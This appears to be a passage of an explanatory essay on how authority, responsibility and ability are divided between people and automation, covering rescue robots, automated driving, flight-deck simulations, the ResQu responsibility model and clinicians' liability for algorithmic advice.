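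The 2006 book's "First Law of Cooperative Systems" is that people and machines are not cooperating "if either you do it all or I do it all". The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 broke this law by dealing with the lost engine power alone until it could do no more. Woods and Hollnagel also criticised scales of automation like Sheridan's, which they saw as measuring how far a machine replaces a person.

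The laws in these books address responsibility less directly than one might expect from the field that named the double bind. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002), a short forerunner of the 2006 book, listed "Laws of Responsibility" as one of four families and called their inclusion quite surprising. These laws held that people create, operate and modify machines for human purposes, however autonomous the machines may be in some conditions. Sanderson summarises the 2006 version as covering the fact that people modify artefacts to achieve their own goals better. Neither statement includes the rule that whoever answers for an outcome must hold matching authority. The 1994 report by Woods and colleagues and the writings of Billings are clearer sources for that rule.

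The laws suggest why responsibility stays with people. "Norbert's Contrast", named after Norbert Wiener, holds that machines are literal-minded and disconnected from the world, while people are sensitive to context and "have a stake in outcomes". That stake gives people a reason to notice when a machine is solving the wrong problem. People in a double bind already have plenty at stake, but this does not give them the power to intervene.

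### Laws for the people who deploy robots

Woods addressed responsibility more directly with Robin Murphy, a computer scientist who works on robots that search collapsed buildings. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) proposed replacements for the three laws that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

| In substance, Asimov's law | In substance, the replacement |
|---|---|
| Robots must not harm people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing. | People must not deploy a robot unless they and the robot, as a working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. |
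| Robots must obey people, unless obeying would break the law against harm. | Robots must respond to people in ways that suit those people's roles. |
| Robots must protect themselves, unless doing so would break either of the other laws. | Robots must have enough autonomy to protect themselves, provided that control passes smoothly to others and the other two laws hold. |

Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods objected that a robot is legally a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. They described accountability as a cycle in which people prepare to explain their decisions and others call on them to do so. A robot would have to take part in that cycle before anyone could treat it as a moral agent. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods complained that the cultural view of robots had always been "anti-people,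 pro-robot".

Rescue work is a demanding test of the new laws. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), from Murphy's research centre, CRASAR, says that there are people behind a rescue robot and people in front of it. In a hypothetical case, a fire service sends a robot into a collapsed apartment block, and an operator outside drives it by radio, using the picture from its camera. Twelve metres in, the concrete cuts off the signal. The robot is close to a trapped woman, and a medic is crawling towards her from the other side.

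The law on deployment applies before the robot goes in. Nobody can predict exactly where the signal will fail, but Murphy and Woods argue that disturbances of some sort are virtually certain, so designers cannot excuse a blackout as bad luck. Someone has to decide in advance what the robot will do:

- It could stop, which is safest for the woman but may leave it blocking the medic.
- It could retrace its route until the signal returns, at the risk of disturbing loose rubble.
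- It could keep searching with nobody supervising it.

The law does not specify which of these to choose, but it makes people responsible for choosing well. In practice, the manufacturer and the fire service would have to test the behaviour and tell the operator about it. Murphy and Woods wrote in 2009 that buyers still could not expect a robot to return or stop automatically after losing a signal.

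They also wanted robots to carry recorders, and teams to have a safety plan and checklists. They proposed that developers ask what a group of experts would write about their robot after an accident. This test is fair when developers apply it early enough to change the design, though it is odd coming from Woods, who had spent years warning against judging people in hindsight. The demand for the "highest" standards is harder to defend in an emergency, when a robot that does nothing sensible after losing its signal may still be the only way to reach someone alive.

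The law on roles determines whom the robot should obey while the operator is cut off. If the woman shouts "stop" because the robot is pushing debris onto her, it should stop. If she tells it to go upstairs and find her son, it should save the message for the rescuers, who decide where to search. The fire service might also allow the medic to move the robot out of the way. Murphy and Woods suggest that a robot might ignore a hacker and ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. Because a person's authority over the robot depends on their role, the robot has to recognise people's roles, which Murphy and Woods said would need significant research.

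The law on self-protection lets the robot protect itself without waiting for its operator. Murphy and Woods observed that operators of bomb-squad and military robots were fully responsible for safety but relied on a delayed picture and a poor interface, often while tired or overloaded. They compared this to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck.

A robot moving at 0.3 metres a second travels 60 centimetres before it stops if the picture arrives half a second late, the operator takes a second to react and the command takes another half second to get back. It will fall into a hole that first appears on camera 40 centimetres ahead. A sensor on the robot that reacts in a tenth of a second would stop it within about three centimetres. Without that sensor, the operator answers for a fall they had no effective authority to prevent, even with a working radio.

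Engineers had known since the 1960s how to stop a remotely driven robot from making dangerous moves without explicit orders. Murphy and Woods thought manufacturers seldom included this safeguard because the extra sensors cost money and customers were too confident that trouble would be rare.

The law also requires control to pass smoothly between robot and operator. If the operator kept pushing the control stick forward during the blackout, the robot could lurch into the woman as soon as the signal returned. A safer robot would stay still, show the operator where it was and what had changed, and wait for the operator to release the stick and confirm.

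Here Murphy and Woods depart from Billings's rule. They accept that a person may not always have complete control, as with envelope protection when a pilot has very little time to react. Billings wanted truly compelling reasons for such limits, but Murphy and Woods treat them as an ordinary part of designing roles. Yet Woods had helped write the 1994 report that quoted Billings's rule with approval.

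### What makes automation a team player

An operator can take over smoothly only with some idea of what the robot has been doing. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two characteristics that designers should build in from the beginning: observability, which means that people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability, which means that they can easily redirect it when they need to intervene. An operator's formal authority over a robot is of little use without both.

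*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) placed these characteristics in a broader account of teamwork. Team members must agree to work together, be able to predict and direct one another, and maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) drew much of this from Clark's research on joint activity.

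Keeping common ground takes effort even among people. At an army exercise that Klein and Woods's group observed, a critical event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander called a staff member to make sure he had seen it, because the display did not show who had noticed the event.

Automation often hides information that people need. For example, it may compensate for ice on an aircraft's wings without alerting the crew, who discover the problem only as the automation nears the limit of its authority, and then take over late and unprepared. Klein, Woods and colleagues wanted automation to signal when it was having trouble, but warned that an alarm with a fixed threshold usually sounds too early or too late. The search robot should therefore report a weakening signal while the operator can still turn it round. A simple alarm for low signal strength might sound constantly in one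 building and only at the last moment in another.

To make automation directable, they recommended "policies", limits on its behaviour that people can change during an operation without rewriting the program. The fire service might forbid the robot to come within a metre of a casualty, then relax the limit once a medic arrived. But nobody outside can change a policy during a blackout, when the robot most needs to act by itself, so the operator has to set the limits before losing contact.

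Klein, Woods and colleagues call the agreement to work together the Basic Compact. It requires members to tell the team before they drop out. A robot that has lost its signal cannot do this, but it can send regular messages while the radio works, so that silence alerts the operator. Even so, Klein, Woods and colleagues did not think any existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. At best, they expected some future machines to be team members as a young child or a novice can be. Such a machine might coordinate well with people and still be unable to answer for anything.

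Coordination also takes time. In 2019 IJtsma found that a spacewalk job could take more of the astronauts' time with robots than without them, because the astronauts had to check the robots' work. Even when automation saves time, managers may fill it with more work. Woods's "law of stretched systems" holds that people exploit any improvement to work harder and faster. If better robots needed less attention, a fire service might give each operator three of them. Each robot would be as observable as before, but the operator would have a third as much time to observe it.

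### Matching authority to ability

The older rule compares only authority and responsibility. In 2012 Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who worked on automated vehicles, added ability. They argued that nobody should answer for more than they have authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Ability here includes time, tools and staff as well as skill. Flemisch and colleagues credit the link between authority and responsibility to 2002 publications by Woods and Cook and by Dekker. Woods uses "double bind" to mean a trap, but they use it to mean a constraint that a good design respects.

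Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres a second when a lorry drops its load 90 metres ahead. The car will reach the load in three seconds, but the driver, whom the system has allowed to look away, needs six seconds to take over. The driver is responsible for the car and may take the wheel at any time, which formally satisfies the older rule. It does not satisfy the new chain, because the driver's authority exceeds their ability for those three seconds. Engineers can correct this by giving the car authority to brake, and its manufacturer should then be responsible for whether it brakes properly.

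Billings would have reached part of this conclusion, since he also wanted pilots to have the means to intervene. His remedy for a lack of ability was better information and more involvement, but no display could give this driver another three seconds.

The chain is incomplete because it would hold even if nobody were responsible for anything. Flemisch and colleagues therefore added that whoever had more control should carry more responsibility, and that the people behind a machine should answer for its share. This restores Fayol's half of the management rule, that those who exercise authority must answer for how they use it.

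Flemisch and colleagues also distinguished the authority to control from the authority to *change* who is in control. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, the automation could usually only suggest a change. It could take over in an emergency, but the driver could still override it. They admitted that this broke their chain, since the driver kept authority without the ability to use it well. They accepted the inconsistency because the law at the time required it.

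HAVEit's designers also tried to prevent the driver and the automation from each leaving the driving to the other. The automation gave up control only when it detected that the driver had taken over, for example by holding the wheel and pressing a pedal. If the driver ignored repeated alarms, the car brought itself to a safe stop.

### Who answers when authority moves

Billings's rule at least makes it clear whom to ask after an accident. Critics can say that shared authority loses this advantage, because when control changes hands several times in a few minutes, each party can claim that another had it. Murphy and Woods place responsibility in "the human groups that have a stake in the robots' activities". These could include the manufacturer, the fire service, the operator and perhaps the agency that paid for the robot, and with so many candidates, it may be that nobody answers for an accident.

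This problem gets worse when more people are involved. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that models of human-machine teamwork tend to assume one person and one machine, but multiple distributed teams respond to events like wildfires and pandemics. At the collapsed building, an incident commander may have ordered the search and an engineer may have approved the route.

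One reply is that the joint system is a unit for design and analysis, and nobody has to treat it as the unit of blame. Murphy and Woods wanted designers to identify in advance the situations that call for a transfer of control and to make the exchange part of each role. With a recorder on the robot, investigators could then establish who had control at each moment. The combined rules of Flemisch and colleagues suggest how a fire service might assign responsibility for the search robot:

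| Stage | What the operator can do | Who should answer, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Good signal | See and redirect the robot, except in sudden danger | The operator for the route, and the manufacturer for the reflexes |
| Weakening signal | Turn back, if the robot gives a warning | The operator for going on after a clear warning |
| No signal | Nothing | The manufacturer and fire service for the behaviour they chose |
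| Signal restored | See the robot but not yet move it | The manufacturer and fire service, until the operator confirms taking control |

This resembles the TCAS rule, under which a controller's responsibility ends and resumes at definite events. It is more precise than naming one commander, and fairer to an operator who could do nothing during the blackout. It works less well when a person and a machine steer at the same time. Flemisch and colleagues compare this shared control to riding a horse on a loose rein, where the rider keeps most of the responsibility. A recorder can show which commands moved a robot, but not whether the operator understood what the robot was about to do.

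The critics are therefore right that "human groups" is too vague to settle who is accountable. The fire service would have to name the accountable people or organisations before the search. Otherwise the operator may well get the blame, since Murphy and Woods observed that manufacturers and organisations still commonly attributed accidents to human error even when the system had been operating autonomously.

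Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argued that when humans and machines share authority, the claim that "the human must have final authority" is correct only in some contexts. They used probability theory to support letting a machine initiate a change of authority in other contexts. Their argument is consistent with Murphy and Woods's view of envelope protection and with HAVEit's emergency braking.

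In their 2024 analysis of the 737 MAX crashes, Dekker and Woods wrote more about supervising automation than commanding it. Like Billings, they noted that designers and the industry, not pilots, give envelope protection its authority. They also wanted supervisors to be able to redirect automation before they have to switch it off, because manual control becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, as automation grows more powerful. They asked everyone who deploys such systems to treat misbehaviour by strong, silent and difficult-to-direct automation as a top-level failure in risk analyses and tests. Like the first of Murphy and Woods's laws, this recommendation places a duty on the people who deploy the machine but leaves open who should answer when they neglect it.

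A recent commentary on automation failures, which credits Woods with the double bind, addresses blame more directly. It covers whether a person could, even in theory, recognise that the automation was failing from the information they had at the time, and whether they could then take control and recover, given their reaction time and the system's own delay. The operator of a search robot with no signal could do neither, so a fire service that held the operator responsible for the robot's movements during the blackout would create a double bind.

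## Two attempts to measure the mismatch

Flemisch and colleagues wrote that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. Applying this rule exactly requires a way to measure all three. Aerospace engineers in the United States have tried to quantify the problem by counting the tasks that a machine performs but a person answers for. Industrial engineers in Israel have tried to do so by estimating how much difference the person makes to the outcome.

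### Counting the tasks that need watching

Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh demonstrated eight measures for comparing ways of dividing work between pilots and automation in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014). One of them counts mismatches between responsibility and authority.

In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) credit Woods with first identifying mismatches between authority and responsibility. They define a person or machine as having authority over a task if it has to carry the task out, and responsibility if it is accountable for the outcome to an organisation, a regulator or the law. A mismatch exists when one party has the authority and another has the responsibility.

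This meaning of authority is narrower than the right and power to decide. A captain who turns on an autopilot and can turn it off at any moment has kept that power, but the count assigns authority to the autopilot. A mismatch is therefore not always a double bind, but it does create work, because the captain has to find out what the autopilot is doing, check it and perhaps step in. Pritchett argues more generally in *Modelling the Work of the Flightdeck* that adding a team member increases the total work, even if each member does less, because the members also have to coordinate.

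### A simulated descent into Los Angeles

*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same flight-deck study in more detail. The study simulated a pilot and a Boeing 747-400 descending from cruising altitude almost to the runway at Los Angeles. The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work, all of which used the autopilot.

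| Arrangement | The pilot's part | Mismatched functions | Pilot actions per flight | Interruptions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Supervises, while controllers' instructions go straight to the flight computer | 3 (vertical path, waypoints, communication) | 543 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | Receives the instructions and programs the computer | 2 (vertical path, waypoints) | 544 | 0.22 |
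| Mixed | Sets height and speed, while the computer follows the route | 1 (waypoints) | 902 | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | Sets heading, height and speed for the autopilot | 0 | 773 | 1.03 |

The researchers simulated 90 flights for each arrangement. Some flights went as planned. On others, the controller cleared the descent late or changed the route, or there was an unexpected tailwind. The simulated pilot used one of three working styles, ranging from reacting only to immediate needs to checking ahead. The researchers also varied how many actions the pilot could handle at once. The action counts in the table come from flights with practically no such limit.

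In the two more automated arrangements, most of the pilot's work was monitoring. The average number of actions fell by about 30%, from 773 in the most manual arrangement to 543 in the most automated. The difference was not statistically significant, partly because the pilot's three styles produced such different counts. Johnson concluded from this result that automation had changed the kind of work without reducing the total, but that conclusion is too strong.

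Simulated pilots dropped much of the monitoring when they were busy or reacted only to immediate needs. If real pilots do the same, much of the check on the automation disappears when they are under the most pressure. But the simulation cannot show that they do, because the modellers gave most monitoring a low priority and left nearly all of it out of the reactive pilot's behaviour.

Fewer mismatches did not always mean a better flight. The more manual arrangements handled a late descent better because the pilot could order a steeper one directly. The more automated arrangements interrupted the pilot's checklists far less often and handled the tailwind better, since it required constant small corrections.

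The counts also depend on Johnson's questionable assumption that the autopilot is responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed because regulators have certified it to control them. But no regulator can discipline an autopilot, and the captain answers for the whole flight. If these three functions count as mismatches too, the scores become six, five, four and three. The ranking stays the same, but the mostly manual arrangement no longer looks free of mismatches. At Amsterdam in 2009, the autothrottle let the airspeed fall until the aircraft stalled, and Johnson would have counted no mismatch for airspeed.

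### Moving responsibility as well

The Los Angeles study kept the pilot's responsibility fixed and changed who performed the tasks. Ijtsma and colleagues varied both. They simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam and divided the work into eight groups of tasks that either the flight crews or the controller could perform. Five ways of assigning the tasks and five ways of assigning responsibility gave 25 combinations. All eight groups are mismatched if the crews perform every task while the controller is responsible for all of them, and none are if the crews are also responsible.

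Ijtsma and colleagues found that the total demand on each party depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it had to do. This is partly because, in the simulation, the responsible party instantly performed a monitoring action whenever another party acted, so handing over a task saved it no actions. Real supervisors check only now and then, sometimes too rarely. Still, the result suggests why relieving controllers of responsibility during a TCAS manoeuvre is useful as well as fair, since they no longer have to supervise an aircraft they can't direct.

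Pritchett argues that American rules do not give pilots this relief. At an aviation conference in San Diego, she said that a person can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome" (Aerospace America, 2026). She based this on the rule that makes the pilot in command, including a remote pilot, directly responsible for the flight. She describes the current law accurately, but legislators and regulators can change it, as the TCAS rule for controllers shows.

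Like Klein, Woods and colleagues, Pritchett wants automation to show what it is doing and to signal when it nears its limits. She adds that it should explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp. These features would make monitoring easier but would not change the mismatch count, which doesn't depend on how much information the autopilot gives the pilot.

One of her suggestions, giving automation some dull work such as routine radio calls, could raise the count. In the Los Angeles study, the highly automated arrangement scored three instead of two because the computer handled communication and the pilot had to confirm it. Her proposal may still be sensible, since checking a routine call is a much smaller task than checking a descent path, and the count weights them equally.

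### The human share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead distinguish role responsibility, the duties for which a person is accountable, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. They name the double bind as one reason the two can differ. Even a person with enough authority may face a machine too opaque to control, or have little effect on the outcome because of the probabilities involved.

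Their measure uses entropy, which in information theory is the average uncertainty of an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has none. The entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over all possible results, where *p* is the probability of each result.

Let *Z* be the action that the person and machine finally take, and let *Y* stand for everything the machine measured, inferred and recommended. The human share is

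Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The person's share is a fraction. Its denominator is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows what the machine did, and its numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's part is known. The model attributes the remaining uncertainty to the person, so the share is zero if the machine's output removes all the uncertainty and one if it removes none.

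In an invented example, an alarm sounds for half of the batches in a factory, and an operator decides whether to reject each batch. She rejects 90% of the batches with an alarm and 10% of those without one. She rejects half of all batches, so the uncertainty about her decision is one bit. Knowing whether the alarm sounded reduces that uncertainty to 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Her share is the remaining fraction of the original bit, about 47%, even though she agrees with the alarm 90% of the time.

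| How often the operator follows the alarm | Uncertainty left once the alarm is known | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits | 1% |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0% |

The operator has the same right to overrule the alarm in every row.

Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon that picks out targets and needs a person to authorise each attack. The person always makes the final decision and can even attack something that the machine has rejected. But a rational person whose own information is much poorer than the machine's will nearly always agree with it. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the human share fell below 20% when the machine's sensitivity, its ability to tell targets from other objects, was more than twice the person's. It was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as sensitive. They concluded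 that policies of keeping a "human in the loop" can mislead, because a person who approves every attack may still have almost no influence on what is attacked.

The share was the same whether the weapon waited for approval or went ahead unless the person objected. Billings thought this choice mattered a great deal, because requiring the pilot's consent might keep the pilot involved. The model cannot test his view because it leaves out time and assumes the person decides equally well under both arrangements.

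A person's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to skill. When the machine was three times as sensitive but the person and the designers valued the outcomes very differently, the share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An operator who dreads killing a civilian far more than the designers did will overrule the machine more often, without being better at recognising civilians.

### An alarm in a dairy

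Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers, and a sensor in each signals when the container is empty. The control-room operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and signals that a full container is empty. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and a few minutes later the production line starts to release green cheese.

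The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time, whereas the alarm is right 99.975% of the time. Even when an operator doubts an alarm, there is a 99.8% chance that the container is empty. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels. Going to look costs about 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty.

The factory gets about 144 alarms a day, so an operator with a 90% reliable memory would doubt about 390 of them in a month of 27 working days. Inspecting the container each time would cost roughly 290,000 shekels a month and save about 4,500. The best policy is therefore to obey every alarm, which makes the operator's share zero.

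Douer and colleagues then described an accident to five people at the factory. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled a container half an hour earlier and was away from the control room when the operator acted on a false alarm and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The factory's shift supervisor, quality manager and chief financial officer held the operator fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed.

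Douer and colleagues report that their earlier laboratory research found a similar difference. When people worked with an automated decision aid, the model could predict both how much they actually contributed and how responsible they felt. But people systematically attributed more responsibility to someone else than to themselves in the same situation. Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character more than by their circumstances.

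The dairy results fit that pattern, but they cover only one person in each job, so they cannot rule out simpler explanations. The operator may have been defending the trade, and the production worker had to clean up after such mistakes.

The managers also had a stronger case than the computed share of zero suggests, because they said the operator should have consulted the supervisor, and the calculation leaves out that option. On the same figures, calling the supervisor about every doubtful alarm would be worthwhile if each call cost less than about 12 shekels, as a short conversation might. An operator who did this would no longer obey every alarm immediately, and the share would rise above zero. The result therefore depends on which choices the modellers included.

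### What the numbers leave out

The two methods can disagree about the same job. At the dairy, the operator presses the button and answers for the result, so a simple count of mismatches is zero, but under the ResQu model the operator contributes nothing. The count would also miss the double bind in the hypothetical expert system for which Woods named it, since the user carries out every action. A modeller could fix the dairy count by listing "decide whether the container is empty" as a separate task and assigning it to the sensor, which would raise the count to one without any change in the factory.

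The ResQu share has a different weakness, because it measures only how well the machine's output predicts the final action. The operator in the batch example would get 100% for ignoring the alarm and tossing a coin, and zero for always doing the opposite of what the alarm indicated. Douer and Meyer avoid such results in their weapon example by assuming that the person is rational and knows how good the machine is.

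Real operators may not be like that. One who approves everything without looking gets the same share, zero, as one who checks each case and finds nothing to correct. Douer and Meyer hope the measure might change how the law treats operators, but a court that relied on the observed share alone would reward inattention. It would do better to compare that share with what a careful operator could have contributed, which the model can also estimate. If a careful operator's share would have been 40% and the actual share was zero, the operator may well have been negligent.

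The share is an average over many cases, so a low share does not settle blame in an accident investigation, which concerns only one. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a paper on legal decisions, notes that people may also consider an actor's authority, duties, opportunities to prevent the error and ability to foresee the consequences. A dairy operator who knew that a particular sensor had failed the day before would have a good reason to check it, even though obeying alarms is the best policy in general.

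Averaging also gives little weight to rare events. An operator who follows an alarm in 999 cases of 1,000 has a share of about 1%, even if the single override prevents an explosion. The harm an explosion would cause affects the result only if it changes the operator's decisions. If an operator has always taken the same action so far, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no result. The model also assumes that the odds stay the same over time and that somebody can estimate them. Nobody could have estimated them for a flaw as rare as the one on Qantas Flight 72.

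Pritchett said in the talk that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal airline flights and that the crew usually handles them without incident. This suggests that human intervention is less rare than it may seem. A model based on accident reports would leave out most of that work.

There is little public sign that manufacturers or regulators have used either method to choose a design since 2024. One reason may be that a full simulation needs a detailed model of the work, and the ResQu share needs probabilities that the designers of a new system seldom have. Douer and Meyer suggest that a rough ratio of the machine's ability to the person's is often enough. The simplest version of the mismatch count needs only a list of tasks, showing who has authority over each and who is responsible for it. *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri,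 Canny and colleagues, 2019) proposes recording authority and responsibility this way when designing and assessing automation. Such a list would not show how serious a mismatch is, but it would require engineers to state, for example, whether the pilot or the manufacturer answers for the airspeed.

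## Clinicians who answer for an algorithm's advice

In a hospital, an algorithm may estimate a patient's risk or mark a suspicious area on a scan, but in principle a licensed nurse or doctor decides what to do and answers for the result. The California Labor Federation told legislators that about 65% of American hospitals use AI tools, most often to predict how inpatients will fare, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026).

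Woods described a similar arrangement in 1985 and predicted that people who could only accept or reject a machine's answers would end up accepting all or rejecting all of them. One difference is that today's software mostly reads the patient's electronic record by itself, so clinicians no longer have to fetch data for it.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes what happened to Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse followed the protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with so much fluid, which might flood her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the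 instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Until the physician stepped in, Hart could either disobey an order or give a treatment he thought dangerous, and he would have been held responsible for either. A protocol and a superior had turned the software's alert into an order, so people at the hospital, not the software, held the authority Hart lacked. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

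Wells and Park (2026) write in *AI Comes for Nursing* that nurses often have to work with untested tools, without guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They cite a nurses' union survey and the Scientific American article, so their claim is not independent evidence of how common such disputes are.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods himself tested how well people filter an algorithm's predictions. In June 2025 they published an experiment with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw one of the following:

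- no AI output
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did well if they were more concerned about patients with emergencies than about other patients. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the three researchers report that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

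A loss of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well participants told the two groups of patients apart. Suppose a nurse's concern without AI averages 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. The best predictions would widen the gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. The worst would almost close it or slightly reverse it, making the nurse more worried about the patients in no danger than about the emergencies.

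Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, though they could have helped participants notice when it was wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, helping when they were right and harming when they were wrong. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them.

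Nurses working without AI had easily handled some of the cases on which the algorithm performed poorly, but participants misjudged those same cases when they saw its misleading predictions. The researchers do not think participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI. Participants were free to disagree with it and nobody had threatened to punish them, so fear of blame cannot explain the result. But they could not reliably tell when they should disagree, which made their authority much less effective than it looked.

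The experiment is limited evidence about hospital wards. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would perform, although the analysis allowed for differences in experience. Participants also had no patient in front of them. Hart knew to refuse because he saw a catheter, and Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at Berkeley, told Scientific American that records leave out details such as how patients walk and answer questions. The results apply best to remote monitoring, which the researchers simulated.

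They also show why a hospital should not judge a tool by its average effect. If 95% of an algorithm's predictions improve nurses' performance by 60% and the other 5% worsen it by 108%, the average is still an improvement of about 52%. But for one patient in 20, the nurse loses all ability to recognise an emergency. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) explains that Morey and Rayo therefore want hospitals to test people and AI together, on cases where the AI does badly as well as those where it does well.

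### How jurors judge a missed diagnosis

For a 2025 experiment in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 of them and a cancer for the other 682. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided against the radiologist.

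| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors sided more often against a radiologist who contradicted a correct AI than against one who made the same mistake without AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI made no significant difference compared with working without one, but at least half of the jurors who did not know the error rate still sided against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI.

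Knowing the AI's error rates made jurors more lenient in both situations. This knowledge removed the extra penalty for contradicting the AI in the brain bleed case, but had a much smaller effect in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn it makes mistakes.

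The penalties give a radiologist a reason to follow up every flag, even a doubtful one. If an AI with the study's error rates flagged 40 scans out of 1,000, about 20 of the flags would be false alarms, and the AI would miss about 10 bleeds among the other 960 scans. A radiologist who always agreed with it would order needless tests for about 20 patients and miss the same bleeds. Baird says that patients have to go through the extra tests that such caution leads to, and that everyone who pays for health care shares the cost. The study did not test how jurors would judge a radiologist whose patient was harmed by a test ordered because of a false alarm.

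In March 2026 the same group published a second experiment, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% sided against the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

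Reading the scan first is a version of the remedy for expert systems in which users solve the problem themselves and then compare answers. It takes longer, but it seems to protect both radiologists and their skill. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so jurors do not judge by the result alone. However, a hospital may decide how its radiologists work with AI, and radiologists who are given time for only one reading would then carry a legal risk they did not choose.

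These opinions come from individuals who read a short description. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury. Neither experiment measured whether radiologists change their decisions because they fear a lawsuit.

### How often clinicians override

If Woods's prediction held everywhere, clinicians would override either almost none or almost all of an algorithm's recommendations. They come close to overriding all conventional drug alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% and warns that clinicians who override by habit can miss important alerts. Override rates for AI systems look more moderate. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found only four that reported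 how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%.

Clinicians may override an alert because they want more information before deciding whether to follow it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers not to rely on a single override rate, because an override may be a justified clinical decision.

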